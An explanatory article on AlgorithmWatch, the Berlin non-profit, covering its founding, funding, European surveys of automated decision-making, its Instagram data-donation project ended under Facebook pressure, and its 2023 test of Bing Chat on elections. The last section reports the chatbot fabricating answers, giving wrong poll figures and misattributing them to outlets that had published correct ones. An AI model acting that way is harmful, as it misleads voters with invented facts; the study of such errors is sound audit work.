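# AlgorithmWatch: the Berlin organisation that monitors automated decisions and AI

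## How AlgorithmWatch began, who funds it, and the Automating Society reports

AlgorithmWatch is a non-profit organisation in Berlin, with a sister organisation in Zurich, that investigates how governments and companies use software to make decisions about people, and campaigns for rules on it. Since 2016 it has published country surveys, lobbied on EU law and run data donation projects, in which volunteers share what a platform shows them. It originally focused on automated decision-making (ADM), the use of software to make, prepare or recommend decisions about people, whether or not the software learns from data. It now describes its concern as "algorithms and Artificial Intelligence", and its recent topics range from face recognition in Georgia to the energy use of data centres.

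### Four founders and a manifesto

AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch on 4 May 2016, during re:publica, an annual Berlin conference on digital society. One founder, Katharina Zweig, was a professor at the Technical University of Kaiserslautern who specialised in algorithms. Her slides from that day, *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, list the other three as Lorena Jaume-Palasí, a legal philosopher at LMU Munich; Lorenz Matzat, a data journalist and founder of lokaler.de; and Matthias Spielkamp, a journalist and founder of the website iRights.info.

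Zweig's slides explain much of what the group was worried about. Zweig used predictive policing to illustrate a long chain of responsibility. Researchers develop a method of analysis and computer scientists implement it. Data scientists choose a method and select data that companies or institutions have collected. Someone interprets the result, and an institution decides what to do about it. Zweig ended the chain by asking who holds all these people to account, and whether it is journalists, politicians, courts or the companies themselves.

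The founders gave their answer in AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, which makes five claims:

1. ADM is never neutral.
2. Those who create an ADM process are responsible for its results, and its designers are not its only creators.
3. ADM has to be intelligible, or democratic control of it is impossible.
4. Democratic societies have a duty to make it intelligible, with a mix of technology, regulation and suitable oversight bodies.
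5. People have to decide how much of their freedom they let ADM pre-empt.

The manifesto also defines its subject as a process. People design a way to gather data, gather it, and write algorithms that analyse the data, interpret the analysis using a human-defined model, and then act automatically using a second human-defined model. Much of the later argument about terminology depends on humans having defined both models.

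AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society 2019* sets out that argument. The editors wrote that "artificial intelligence" is a fuzzy term and suggests a human-like autonomy and intention that machines do not have. By most definitions, it also excludes simple points systems that rank benefit claimants, though these can change a claimant's life. The editors spoke of ADM "systems" to include the decision to automate, so that anyone examining a welfare fraud detector would ask about bias in its data and also whether the government had bought it to make up for cuts in the number of case workers.

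Spielkamp (2019), in *Mind The Algorithm*, used the case of Austria's job service to argue that "the computer decided" is never an excuse. The service's statistical model sorted job seekers by their chances of finding work, and the service planned to give the most support to the middle group. The model lowered women's scores if they had care duties but ignored men's care duties. Defenders called this an accurate picture of the labour market. Spielkamp replied that people had chosen to base policy on it.

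The manifesto's definition had ended with automatic action, but by 2019 AlgorithmWatch also counted decision support, such as a tool that only recommends something to an official. The term also covers speed cameras and news recommendation. Such a broad category helps in finding systems but makes them hard to count, which affects the surveys described below. The editors also wanted to confine public debate to current or imminent systems, and dismissed talk of superintelligence as speculation that distracts from them. AlgorithmWatch took the same view in a position paper of September 2025.

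### Money and ownership

The organisation is a gGmbH, a German limited company with charitable status. According to AlgorithmWatch's *financial statement as at 31.12.2025* (2026), it took in about €2.01 million in 2025. Grants made up €1.93 million of that, or 96%, against 88% the year before. Donations fell from about €92,000 to €35,000, and fees for lectures and studies brought in barely €2,400. It employed 27 people on average, up from 21.5, and staff took two-thirds of its spending. The year closed with a loss of about €10,000. Reserves of some €604,000 would cover roughly three and a half months at the 2025 rate of spending. (The English translation of the auditor's opinion, dated April 2026, gives 2024 as the year under audit, apparently a leftover from the previous year's text.)

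Three people own the company. Spielkamp, who is also its managing director, holds €12,503 of the €25,005 in share capital, and Christina Elmer and Angela Müller hold €6,251 each. The accounts round this to 50, 25 and 25%, but Spielkamp's stake is one euro larger than the other two together. A charitable company may not pay profits to its owners, so the shares give them control but no profits. AlgorithmWatch's *Shareholders* page describes Elmer as a professor of digital and data journalism at TU Dortmund and Müller as the head of the Zurich organisation and a member of the executive board in Berlin. Spielkamp and Müller, who help run AlgorithmWatch, therefore own three-quarters of it. Jaume-Palasí, Matzat and Zweig no longer own shares, and neither the accounts nor the shareholder page says when they left.

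AlgorithmWatch's funders are harder to identify. In the accounts, it attributes its grants only to "foundations and other non-profit organizations in Germany and abroad", without names or amounts. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that checks its entries with a language model, lists the main funders for 2022 as the Alfred Landecker Foundation, Stiftung Mercator, Deutsche Postcode Lotterie, the Schöpflin Foundation and two federal ministries. That list is second-hand and four years old, but an undated AlgorithmWatch notice partly supports it, announcing three years of core funding from Schöpflin for fundraising and for sharpening the organisation's advocacy positions.

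As safeguards, AlgorithmWatch publishes its accounts and has a supervisory board of three unpaid members, including the former federal justice minister Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger. However, the board oversees a managing director who is also the largest owner, and AlgorithmWatch has taken money from federal ministries while examining the state's use of automation. Because grants run out every few years, funders also have a say in which subjects get studied. None of this is evidence that a funder has ever altered a finding, but it is a reason to want the annual accounts to list funders and the sums they give.

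### How the surveys were made

AlgorithmWatch produced its first large project, the report *Automating Society*, with Bertelsmann Stiftung, a large German foundation, and with a grant from the Open Society Foundations. It presented the report in the European Parliament on 29 January 2019, at the invitation of three members from different political groups. The debate about automated decision-making had until then relied on American examples, such as risk scores for prisoners seeking parole, and the editors wanted to show that Europe had systems of its own.

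They recruited journalists, academics and lawyers in 12 EU countries who knew the local language and politics. Each contributor covered the public debate, proposals for regulation, the oversight bodies and, under the heading "ADM in Action", systems in use. The editors left out products from companies outside the EU, and when they were unsure whether something counted as ADM, they usually included it. Each contributor had about five days, which the editors acknowledged ruled out investigative research and freedom of information requests. They called the result an "explorative study". According to the foundation's reframe[Tech] project, the contributors gathered more than 60 case studies.

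The 2019 Automating Society report mostly recommended building competence through better-trained civil servants, oversight bodies able to probe a model for bias, and money for civil society. It also called for new legal tools to address collective harms, and the reasoning still holds up. Lawyers had looked to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to control automated decisions. But software that sends more police patrols to one neighbourhood may use no personal data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. Anti-discrimination law does not help either, because the harm falls on the whole district and the software has singled out no individual.

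The second, larger edition followed in October 2020. In his talk *Automating Society 2020*, the report's project manager, Fabio Chiusi (2020), said the team had more than 40 people, over 30 of them researchers and journalists from the countries concerned. They covered 16 countries, adding Estonia, Greece, Portugal and Switzerland, and reframe[Tech] (2020) counted over 100 use cases. Journalistic stories and short comics accompanied the catalogue.

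AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* took a harder tone than before. Chiusi opened it with British students marching against the software that had set their exam grades, and concluded that Europe had already automated society. The team found face recognition, nearly absent a year earlier, in schools, stadiums, airports and casinos. It also found secrecy everywhere, including a Polish law under which anyone who discloses the algorithm behind the country's system for spotting criminal bank accounts risks up to five years in prison. The team found few convincing benefits and judged that most uses put people at risk more than they helped them. It did credit a few systems, including VioGén, which Spanish authorities have used since 2007 to assess the risk of domestic violence, and a Portuguese check on medical prescriptions that had reportedly cut fraud by 80% in a year.

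The 2020 report also described successful challenges to automated systems. In February 2020, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Swedish journalists forced the release of the code used to decide benefit applications in the town of Trelleborg. This time AlgorithmWatch's demands included specific laws. It wanted an EU law requiring every member state to keep a public register of the ADM systems its authorities use, legally guaranteed access to data for public-interest research, methods for auditing algorithms, national centres of expertise, and a ban on public face recognition that might amount to mass surveillance.

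### One entry in full: Poland's three profiles

Entries in these catalogues usually run to a paragraph or two. The sociologist Alek Tarkowski wrote one of the fuller entries, on Polish job centres, for the Polish chapter of AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society* (2019). Other sources let us follow the job centres' system from the first question to its abolition.

From May 2014, Polish job centres used a 24-item questionnaire to profile anyone who registered as unemployed. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes how this worked. The job centre already had eight of the data points from registration, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A clerk collected the others in an interview and had to choose each answer from a fixed list, even though the questions sounded open. "What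 is the main obstacle for returning to the job market", for example, had 22 possible answers. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, and a high score meant the person looked hard to employ. The software sorted the points under two headings, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", weighted the totals, compared them with fixed thresholds and proposed one of three profiles.

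The profile determined what help a person could get. People in profile I were assumed to need little beyond job placement. Those in profile II had access to the widest range of training and subsidised work, but also had the most duties. People in profile III were offered the least, because they lost access to the regular programmes and were left with special ones, which hardly existed in many places. Niklas reports that 2% of Poland's registered unemployed were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

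The clerk could overrule the software, and the ministry insisted that it was only an advisory tool. Official figures that Tarkowski cites show that clerks changed the result in fewer than 1% of cases. Some clerks obeyed the software blindly, but Niklas reports that others fitted the profile to what the unemployed person wanted, and that applicants tried to game the questions. A clerk who knew which answers led to profile II could get that result without overruling the software, so the 1% figure does not show how often clerks simply deferred to it.

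The ministry's internal papers, which came out later, show that officials began with the proportions they wanted, about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, and adjusted the formula until a trial run produced them. They had not estimated anyone's real chances of finding work, which the scores seemed to measure. An applicant's profile therefore depended partly on how the ministry wanted to spread a small budget. This illustrates the manifesto's second claim well, but Tarkowski's entry does not mention it.

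The scoring rules were secret for two years, until the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that campaigns against surveillance, obtained them in 2016 through a freedom of information request and a court case. That year, Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal. In its ruling of 6 June 2018, *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*, the Tribunal struck down the clause that had let the minister regulate the profiling data by decree, and gave parliament 12 months to act. It rejected the commissioner's other complaint, holding that the lack of a separate appeal against a profile was constitutional. The judges ruled on who may authorise the collection of personal data, not on whether the scoring was fair or accurate.

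Parliament could have kept the system by copying the decree into a statute, but by then few people supported it. Spielkamp mentions in his essay that the state audit office had found it inefficient and discriminatory towards single mothers and people with disabilities, among others. Flaszyńska (2020), in *Profilowanie pomocy dla osoby bezrobotnej*, adds that profiling had become routine and that the support offered to people far from the labour market was symbolic. The Sejm, the lower house, abolished the profiles in its *Ustawa o zmianie ustawy o promocji zatrudnienia i instytucjach rynku pracy* (2019), which took effect on 14 June 2019. Job centres then had to draw up an individual plan for each person within 60 days of registration, taking account of education and experience.

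AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have influenced this outcome. The court ruled more than seven months before *Automating Society* appeared, in a case that Polish organisations had built. The entry presented the story in English, alongside similar systems elsewhere, while Austria was preparing its own three-group model.

### What a catalogue can prove

A good entry proves only that a system exists or existed, and some entries don't prove even that. The 2019 report opened with a Finnish company that offered to profile job applicants by scanning their private email and boasted that hardly any candidate refused. The editors had checked with the Finnish data protection ombudsman whether the service was legal, but nobody seems to have established that anyone used it. Half a year later, Spielkamp wrote that the company had never had any customers and had been trying to profit from the hype about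 AI. In the Polish chapter, "ADM in Action" likewise includes a fraud detection project that the national health fund had only announced.

The method cannot show how common ADM systems are. Contributors recorded the cases they could find, and a system gets noticed when it causes a scandal, a campaigner sues over it or a vendor advertises it. Systems that attract no attention are left out, whether they work well or badly. Chiusi wrote in 2020 that the deployment of ADM had "vastly increased in just over a year", but the counts don't support so strong a claim. They rose from about five cases per country (some 60 in 12 countries) to about six (some 100 in 16), and better searching could account for the whole difference. The rise of face recognition is more believable because contributors in many countries came across it independently, but the catalogue has no baseline for that either.

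The judgement that most systems do more harm than good has even less support. The evidence for the Portuguese and Slovenian successes consists of reports of less fraud and the tax authorities' own claims, and the evidence for many of the failures comes from opponents. Hardly any entry compares people whom a system handled with similar people whom it did not. The Polish entry has no information on whether anybody in any profile found a job. In *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?*, a study of the same algorithm, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska explain that such gaps are common because access to algorithms is restricted, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a model is sound or its data reliable. AlgorithmWatch conceded in 2020 that a true judgement of the effects would need more transparency and more data. That concession is in tension with its verdict on "the vast majority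 of uses", but it is better supported and leads directly to the demand for registers.

### The registers, six years on

AlgorithmWatch wanted each register entry to state the system's purpose, the logic of its model and who developed it, in a form that both people and computers can read. All public bodies would have to disclose this information, as would private firms whose systems significantly affect people or society. AlgorithmWatch's later paper *Automated Decision-Making Systems in the Public Sector* again puts registers first, with the caveat that transparency is necessary but not sufficient. The reason for the caveat was already in the 2020 survey, which found that public bodies in Spain and France rarely followed those countries' transparency rules.

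Amsterdam and Helsinki opened municipal registers in September 2020, just before the second report came out. The Dutch government launched a national algorithm register in December 2022, and Britain, outside the EU, requires its central government departments to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use. The EU has no general obligation of the kind AlgorithmWatch asked for. The closest equivalent is the database of high-risk systems under the AI Act, but that law covers AI rather than automated decision-making in general. A points system with rules written entirely by hand by a ministry, like the one in the Polish job centres, would probably fall outside it.

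## The Instagram monitoring project and its end under pressure from Facebook

Large online platforms disclose little about how they rank what people see, so AlgorithmWatch turned to data donation, using software that volunteers install in their own browsers. It took part in a data donation project on Google in 2017 and used the method on Instagram in 2020. Instagram belongs to Facebook (the parent company was renamed Meta in October 2021).

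### The forerunner: Google before the 2017 election

The Google project tested the activist Eli Pariser's idea of the "filter bubble", in which personalised results confine each person to information that matches their existing views. Six German state media authorities commissioned the test, which Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) describe in *What did you see?*. Zweig's group developed a browser plug-in with Matzat's company, lokaler. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google and Google News for the names of the same seven parties and nine leading politicians. It then sent the first page of results to a server, along with the user's approximate location, browser language and login status.

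People installed the plug-in 4,384 times. After discarding faulty data, the team had search results from 1,705 users for the five weeks before the election of 24 September. A bug in the first Firefox version gave all its users the same ID, and the team lost a third of the links donated from Google searches as a result.

Since every browser sent the same queries at about the same time, differences between two people's results had to come from Google. There were few differences. In the interim report by Krafft, Gamer and colleagues, *Filterblase geplatzt?*, two people shared an average of seven or eight results out of about nine, not counting news boxes and advertisements. Many of the differences were regional, such as links to a party's local branch. The clearest exception was a small group whom Google apparently took for speakers of other languages, probably because of their search settings.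 For some of them, searches for the CSU, the Bavarian conservative party, returned results for Colorado State University.

Krafft and colleagues concluded that Google was not creating isolated filter bubbles for these searches. The donors had selected themselves, but the team assumed that a representative group would have produced similar results on personalisation. The plug-in's automatic queries also slightly disturbed what it was measuring, causing a visible jump in Google's own statistics for less popular names, such as the left-wing politician Dietmar Bartsch.

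The team thought a similar study of social networks was impossible for the time being because the networks offered researchers no suitable technical interface. Instagram had none either, so AlgorithmWatch read the page in volunteers' browsers.

### How the add-on worked

AlgorithmWatch launched the Instagram project on 3 March 2020, and about 1,500 people installed its add-on over the following 14 months. *Undress or fail* (Schacht 2020) describes the method used in the first investigation. Each volunteer followed three of the accounts the team was monitoring. The add-on opened the volunteer's Instagram homepage at regular intervals and checked the posts at the top, usually 12 of them. Whenever one came from a monitored account, the add-on reported the encounter to a database. The team also collected the monitored accounts' posts, whether or not any volunteer saw them. Some data about other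 people's posts also reached the server, but AlgorithmWatch says its software deleted that data on arrival.

Schacht compared the posts volunteers saw with the posts published. The team could not compare one feed with another, as Zweig's group had done, because Instagram users do not all send the same query. If 13% of the published posts show a bikini and bikinis do not affect the ranking, then about 13% of the posts volunteers see should show one. Dividing the share seen by the share published gives a ratio, and a ratio above 1 means that such posts appear more often than expected. The calculation assumes that a volunteer could have seen any post from the accounts they followed, though in practice this depended on when the add-on checked their feed.

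The add-on was also limited to Instagram's desktop version and left out Stories, the posts that vanish after 24 hours. Nicolas Kayser-Bril, the journalist who ran the project, told de Valk in *AlgorithmWatch maps Instagram's political impact* that nobody outside the company knew whether the phone app ranked posts the same way.

### Bare skin

*Undress or fail*, a 2020 article by Kayser-Bril, presented the first results. It was based on 26 of the eventual 1,500 volunteers and on 37 people in 12 countries who used Instagram for business, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion or beauty. Between February and May the 37 business users published 1,737 posts with 2,400 photos. Google's image recognition software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21% of these posts, but in 30% of those that appeared in the volunteers' feeds. Posts with scantily dressed women were 54%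 more likely to appear and those with bare-chested men 28% more likely, while posts showing food or landscapes were about 60% less likely.

Schacht used a slightly different selection of the data, with 41 accounts, and got similar results:

| Posts showing | Share of posts published | Share of posts seen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women in underwear or bikinis | 244 of 1,831 (13.3%) | 609 of 2,924 (20.8%) | +56% |
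| Bare-chested men or bodybuilders | 129 of 1,831 (7.0%) | 278 of 2,924 (9.5%) | +35% |
| Anything the software rated "racy" | 705 of 1,831 (38.5%) | 1,413 of 2,924 (48.3%) | +26% |

These differences passed a standard significance test, but the test treats every encounter as a separate piece of evidence. The roughly 3,000 encounters involved only 549 different posts, and a few volunteers supplied most of the data, so the result is less certain than the test suggests. Schacht also checked volunteers one by one and found that about a third did not fit the pattern.

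Another problem is that the ratio pools all the accounts. Kayser-Bril told de Valk that a picture of a woman in a bikini was 54% more likely to appear than a picture of the same woman fully clothed, but the study did not make that comparison. If Instagram ranked a fitness model's account above a cook's, for whatever reason, bikinis would be over-represented in the feeds even if the model's clothed pictures did just as well as the bikini ones. Comparing posts only within each account would have solved this, but with so few volunteers there would have been little data for each account.

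Facebook replied that Instagram ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown an interest in, "not on arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Kayser-Bril pointed to a patent published in 2015, in which Facebook engineers described scoring pictures by expected engagement and listed the "state of undress" of the people in them as a possible input. The patent shows that the engineers had considered this, but not that Instagram does it. A system that promotes whatever gets the most likes will favour swimwear if users like it, even without detecting it, so Facebook's statement and AlgorithmWatch's finding could both be true. The cause hardly matters to small businesses such as that of one food entrepreneur with 53,000 followers, who told Kayser-Bril that her posts reached few of them unless they showed her in swimwear.

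Kayser-Bril conceded that the results "fall short of a comprehensive audit" and that nobody could draw definitive conclusions without Facebook's internal data, but the headline, "Instagram's algorithm strong-arms users into showing skin", left out these caveats.

### Politicians

For its second investigation, AlgorithmWatch worked with the Dutch broadcaster NOS, the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer and the data journalists of Pointer before the Dutch general election of March 2021. This time, each volunteer followed three politicians. AlgorithmWatch concluded that Instagram "probably" favours pictures of faces and pushes down pictures that contain text. SIDN fonds, a Dutch foundation that helped pay for the work, concluded in *TAMI* that politicians do better with selfies than with images that carry a substantive message. Facebook disputed this finding as well.

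The Munich newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung then used the add-on for the German election of September 2021. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm*, hundreds of volunteers donated data between 13 April and 13 July, and the newspaper found that posts by politicians of the far-right AfD appeared much higher in the volunteers' feeds, on average, than those of other parties' politicians. Posts about crime and rents also did better, after allowing for how recent and how popular they were.

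AlgorithmWatch warned that this did not prove that Instagram favours the far right. The volunteers might have been more interested in AfD posts, though AlgorithmWatch thought this very unlikely. It took more seriously the possibility that AfD politicians benefit from the preference the Dutch study had found, because they post more faces and less text. The Dutch study had detected no advantage for the far right, but it had followed few far-right politicians, and a couple of very large accounts had dominated the data on them. Süddeutsche Zeitung avoided that problem by monitoring the same number of accounts for every party.

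Data donation could show that some kinds of post reached these volunteers more often or appeared higher up, but not how much of this was due to a rule in the software, the volunteers' own habits or the skill of the people posting. AlgorithmWatch could not separate these effects because it had no way to vary one factor while holding the others constant, as Facebook could on its own servers.

### "More formal engagement"

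Facebook at first only criticised the research. On 28 May 2020 it called the work "flawed in a number of ways", and on 2 March 2021 it said it had found "a number of issues" with the method. AlgorithmWatch complains that the company never listed the flaws. In early May 2021, about three weeks into the German data collection, Facebook asked for a meeting. At the meeting, it said that the project broke its terms of service and that the company would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not "resolve" the matter on Facebook's terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a thinly veiled threat to sue.

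The first of Facebook's two arguments was that its terms forbid anyone to collect data from its products "using automated means". AlgorithmWatch answered that the volunteers were only looking at their own feeds and choosing to share them. This does not really deny the breach, since the add-on was plainly automated. AlgorithmWatch's better point was that Facebook can change its terms at 30 days' notice, so if the terms decide the matter, the company can forbid any study of itself.

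The second argument concerned the GDPR, since volunteers' feeds contained pictures by people who had never agreed to take part. AlgorithmWatch replied that anyone could see from its published source code that the server deleted such data immediately. Immediate deletion greatly reduces the harm, but it does not quite settle the legal point, because collecting personal data counts as processing under the GDPR even if the data is then deleted. AlgorithmWatch might have relied on the law's allowances for research and journalism. No court ever considered the question, because AlgorithmWatch ended the project on 13 July 2021 and deleted its data, leaving only anonymised copies with its media partners. It said that an organisation of its size could not risk a lawsuit against a company worth a trillion dollars. The closure left Süddeutsche Zeitung without the project's data for the second half of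 the election campaign.

AlgorithmWatch made the story public on 13 August, and Facebook denied its version. "We did not threaten to sue them," a spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation, adding that the company had contacted the group repeatedly to find a way for the project to continue without violating users' privacy. The denial may be literally accurate, since the words AlgorithmWatch quotes do not mention a lawsuit. But Facebook had just accused a small organisation of breaking both a contract and a law, so "more formal engagement" very likely meant involving lawyers.

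A similar case in New York had prompted AlgorithmWatch to speak out. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, which used a browser add-on to collect the political advertisements that Facebook showed to volunteers. The Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, reports that Facebook sent them a cease-and-desist letter two weeks before the 2020 presidential election. In August 2021 Facebook closed their accounts, citing a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. Two days later the agency wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not require the closures and that the agency supported this kind of research. Facebook's privacy argument then looked much weaker, at least in the American case, but the agency's letter does not bear on whether AlgorithmWatch complied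 with European law.

### The right to data under the DSA

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, was still a draft, and AlgorithmWatch used the closure to campaign for a right to platform data. It wanted access for journalists and civil society organisations as well as academics, and had proposed that independent intermediary bodies handle the data so that platforms could not use privacy as an excuse to refuse. It also argued that researchers could not depend on the data a company chose to share. In December 2019, days before a British general election, almost half the British advertisements disappeared from Facebook's public Ad Library. In September 2021, academics who had accepted Facebook's terms learned that the data it had given them was wrong.

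The final law of 2022 met some of these demands. Article 40 gives researchers two routes to data from the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Both routes are for research into the "systemic risks" listed in Article 34, which include gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights.

Under paragraph 12, researchers apply directly to the platform for publicly accessible data. Non-profit organisations qualify if they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. Under paragraph 4, "vetted" researchers can also get internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks the application and orders the platform to provide the data. These applicants must belong to a research organisation, though the law's preamble extends that term to civil society groups that do scientific research.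 The law does not give journalists a separate right of access.

The second route could not open until the European Commission set out the procedure in a delegated act, which took effect on 29 October 2025, more than four years after the Instagram project ended. The act sets up a common application portal and a process for settling disputes. Its preamble gives examples of data researchers may request, including records of what individual users were shown, data used to personalise recommendations and the results of a platform's tests of new features. Researchers could use such data to settle whether Instagram favours pictures that show bare skin.

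The first route would have helped the Instagram project little, because a volunteer's personal feed is not publicly accessible. Article 40 also does not expressly protect data donation. However, in preliminary findings of July 2024, which the software developer Willison quotes, the Commission objected that X, formerly Twitter, barred eligible researchers from scraping its public data and directed them to an interface that was hard to access or disproportionately expensive.

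AlgorithmWatch tried the first route itself while building a system to detect the promotion of "nudify" apps on large platforms. These apps turn ordinary photographs of people into nude or sexualised images without their consent. Marsh describes the attempt in *Sexualized images on X*. In June 2025 AlgorithmWatch applied to X under paragraph 12. X refused, saying the application failed to show a connection with the systemic risks in Article 34. That reason is weak, because Article 34 names gender-based violence. According to the DSA Data Access Collaboratory, which tracks such requests, X had also turned down many other researchers in exactly the same words. AlgorithmWatch complained through X's online form in July and later wrote to individual members of staff, but got no answer.

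Other companies treated AlgorithmWatch better. Apple and Google gave it access to app store data without much trouble. In early tests, AlgorithmWatch had difficulty finding the most obvious nudify apps in their stores. Meta offered data through an official tool but set burdensome conditions, some of which make it harder to report content that breaks the rules. In October 2025, the Commission had provisionally found that both Meta and TikTok made it too difficult for researchers to get public data.

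In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access and, PBS reports, partly for blue check marks that could mislead users. Marsh welcomed the fine but called it hesitant after such long-running violations; it came 17 months after the preliminary findings. Users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, then produced large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women and children. On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation. *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) places it under Articles 34 and 35, the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission was thus treating non-consensual sexual images on X as a possible systemic risk. Seven months earlier, X had told AlgorithmWatch that its research on such images had no proven link to one.

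## The Bing Chat study: what a chatbot told voters in 2023

In 2023 AlgorithmWatch tested Microsoft's Bing Chat with AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates the algorithms of large technology companies. They asked the chatbot about the state elections in Bavaria and Hesse on 8 October and the Swiss federal election on 22 October. The researchers could put the questions themselves, whereas AlgorithmWatch's work on Instagram had depended on volunteers.

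Bing Chat, which Microsoft has since renamed Copilot, combined a search engine with GPT-4, a large language model made by OpenAI. Such a model writes text by predicting likely next words, and without a search engine it can use only its training data. Bing Chat turned the user's question into a search query, ranked the web pages it found, extracted snippets from them and used these to write an answer with links. Errors could arise if the search found a poor page or if the model misreported a good one.

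### From 3,515 questions to 1,374 coded answers

The questions came out of a workshop with political scientists, communication researchers, computer scientists and journalists from public broadcasters in Bavaria, Hesse and Switzerland, according to AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics in *Generative AI and elections* (2023). (Christina Elmer, now a part-owner of AlgorithmWatch, was one of the academics.) The group tried to think of what voters would ask before an election, such as how to vote, who was standing and what the polls showed. It added questions about Hubert Aiwanger, Bavaria's deputy premier and leader of the Freie Wähler party, who had allegedly handed out an antisemitic leaflet at school decades earlier.

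From 21 August to 2 October, the team used automated browsers to put the questions to Bing Chat. Each session used a fresh browser with a Swiss or German internet address and a local voter's language settings, and the chatbot stayed in its default "Balanced" style. Microsoft's checks against automated access repeatedly interrupted the work. The team had written 3,515 prompts but could use only 867. By repeating some, it collected 5,759 conversations, and 13 people from the two organisations coded 1,374 of these by hand.

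An answer counted as a factual error if it contained something plausible but wrong, or something entirely made up. An answer with no error counted as evasive if it refused the question, answered a different one, challenged the question or added a disclaimer. The rest counted as accurate. A correct answer with a warning that it might be incomplete therefore counted as evasive, which makes the chatbot look somewhat less accurate than it was.

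By the counts, 420 answers (30.6%) contained a factual error, 538 (39.2%) were evasive and 416 (30.3%) were accurate. The report's text at one point swaps the first and last figures, giving 30% for errors and 31% for accurate answers, and its summary rounds the error rate up to "one third". Results differed widely by language:

| Language | Answers coded | Accurate | Evasive | Factual error | Errors among non-evasive answers |
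|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 259 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 28% |
| German | 792 | 28% | 35% | 37% | 57% |
| French | 323 | 19% | 58% | 24% | 56% |
| All | 1,374 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 50% |

The chatbot seems to have made fewer errors in French than in German only because it avoided answering more of the French questions. When it gave a direct answer, it was wrong more than half the time in both languages. Some of the gap with English may be due to the country rather than the language, because the team asked in French only in Switzerland, where 17% of all answers were accurate, compared with 51% in Hesse.

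Bing Chat did especially badly on polls. On 12 September it put the Freie Wähler at 4% in Bavaria, while polls had them at 12 to 17%, according to AlgorithmWatch's interim findings, *ChatGPT and Co* (October 2023). A party needs 5% to enter the Bavarian parliament, so anyone who believed the figure might have thought a vote for the Freie Wähler would be wasted. Bing Chat also said in other answers that the leaflet scandal had reduced the party's support, when that support had grown. It often attributed its wrong numbers to news outlets that had published the correct ones.

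The chatbot could also answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. The researchers asked 13 times in German who was standing in Hesse. On 21 August the chatbot named Volker Bouffier for the conservative CDU, though he had left politics more than a year before. Three days later it named the right candidates, and a week after that it was wrong again. It did not make fewer errors as the elections approached.

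It is hard to say how often real voters would have met such errors, because the researchers invented the prompts. Some were leading, such as one asking why there were corruption allegations against a named candidate. Nine frequently repeated questions produced 372 of the coded answers, more than a quarter. One of these asked who would join the Swiss government later that year, which nobody could have known in August. Usually one person coded each answer, and a second joined only when the first was undecided, so there is no measure of how often coders would have disagreed.

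The team also tested only the default setting, "Balanced". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft "unable or unwilling" to fix Bing Chat misinformation issues, says AlgorithmWatch* (2023), this setting mixed Microsoft's own models with GPT-4 and reportedly made more errors than "Precise", which used GPT-4 alone. Testing the default was reasonable, since most people don't change it. A bigger gap is that nobody put the same questions to ordinary Bing search, or measured whether any voter read the chatbot's answers, believed them or voted differently.

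### Microsoft's reply and the retest

Shortly before the German elections, AlgorithmWatch sent Microsoft six prompts that had produced bad answers. Microsoft replied that it had made significant improvements, that Bing Chat now based its answers on the top search results, and that it had corrected some of those answers. It also recommended the more exact setting. Spielkamp objected that the company had fixed individual answers but not the structural problem.

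In November the researchers tested this objection. They ran the six prompts again, at least twice each, along with 14 that Microsoft had not seen. Bing Chat now gave correct Bavarian poll figures and described the Aiwanger leaflet accurately. On an Aiwanger question that Microsoft had not seen, it gave no direct answer and pointed to news articles. It refused to recommend Telegram channels for news about the Swiss vote, though before the elections it had recommended four, three of them extremist or close to it. But it still placed Swiss candidates in the wrong cantons, and it fabricated two of three answers about corruption allegations. Some of its answers on the subject cited AlgorithmWatch's own press release about the chatbot's errors.

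The small retest showed that Microsoft had not fixed the problem across the board. WIRED's reporters also got many of the same bad answers when they used the same prompts, according to *Microsoft's AI Chatbot Replies to Election Questions With Conspiracies* (2023). But the answers to at least three of the six shared prompts had improved in the retest, so AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics went too far in concluding that Microsoft was "unable or unwilling to fix the problem". Microsoft told WIRED that it was still addressing issues and preparing its tools for the 2024 elections.

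The DSA requires companies to reduce systemic risks, expressly including harm to elections, and the European Commission had classed Bing as a search engine large enough for this duty to apply. Microsoft did not answer when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it regarded the errors as such a risk. Its first transparency report on Bing under the law, from November 2023, mentioned the chatbot once and did not explain how Microsoft would protect elections from the chatbot's mistakes. The Commission called the findings highly relevant and reserved the right to act. Because the law requires companies to reduce risks but not to guarantee correct answers, a high error rate would not prove a breach without evidence about what Microsoft had done to lower it.

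### Does mathematics make the errors unavoidable?

The researchers also argued that errors like these follow from mathematics. They cited Rice's theorem, which holds that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. They inferred from this that software cannot properly handle "semantics" and that a language model's errors are "bound to be structural".

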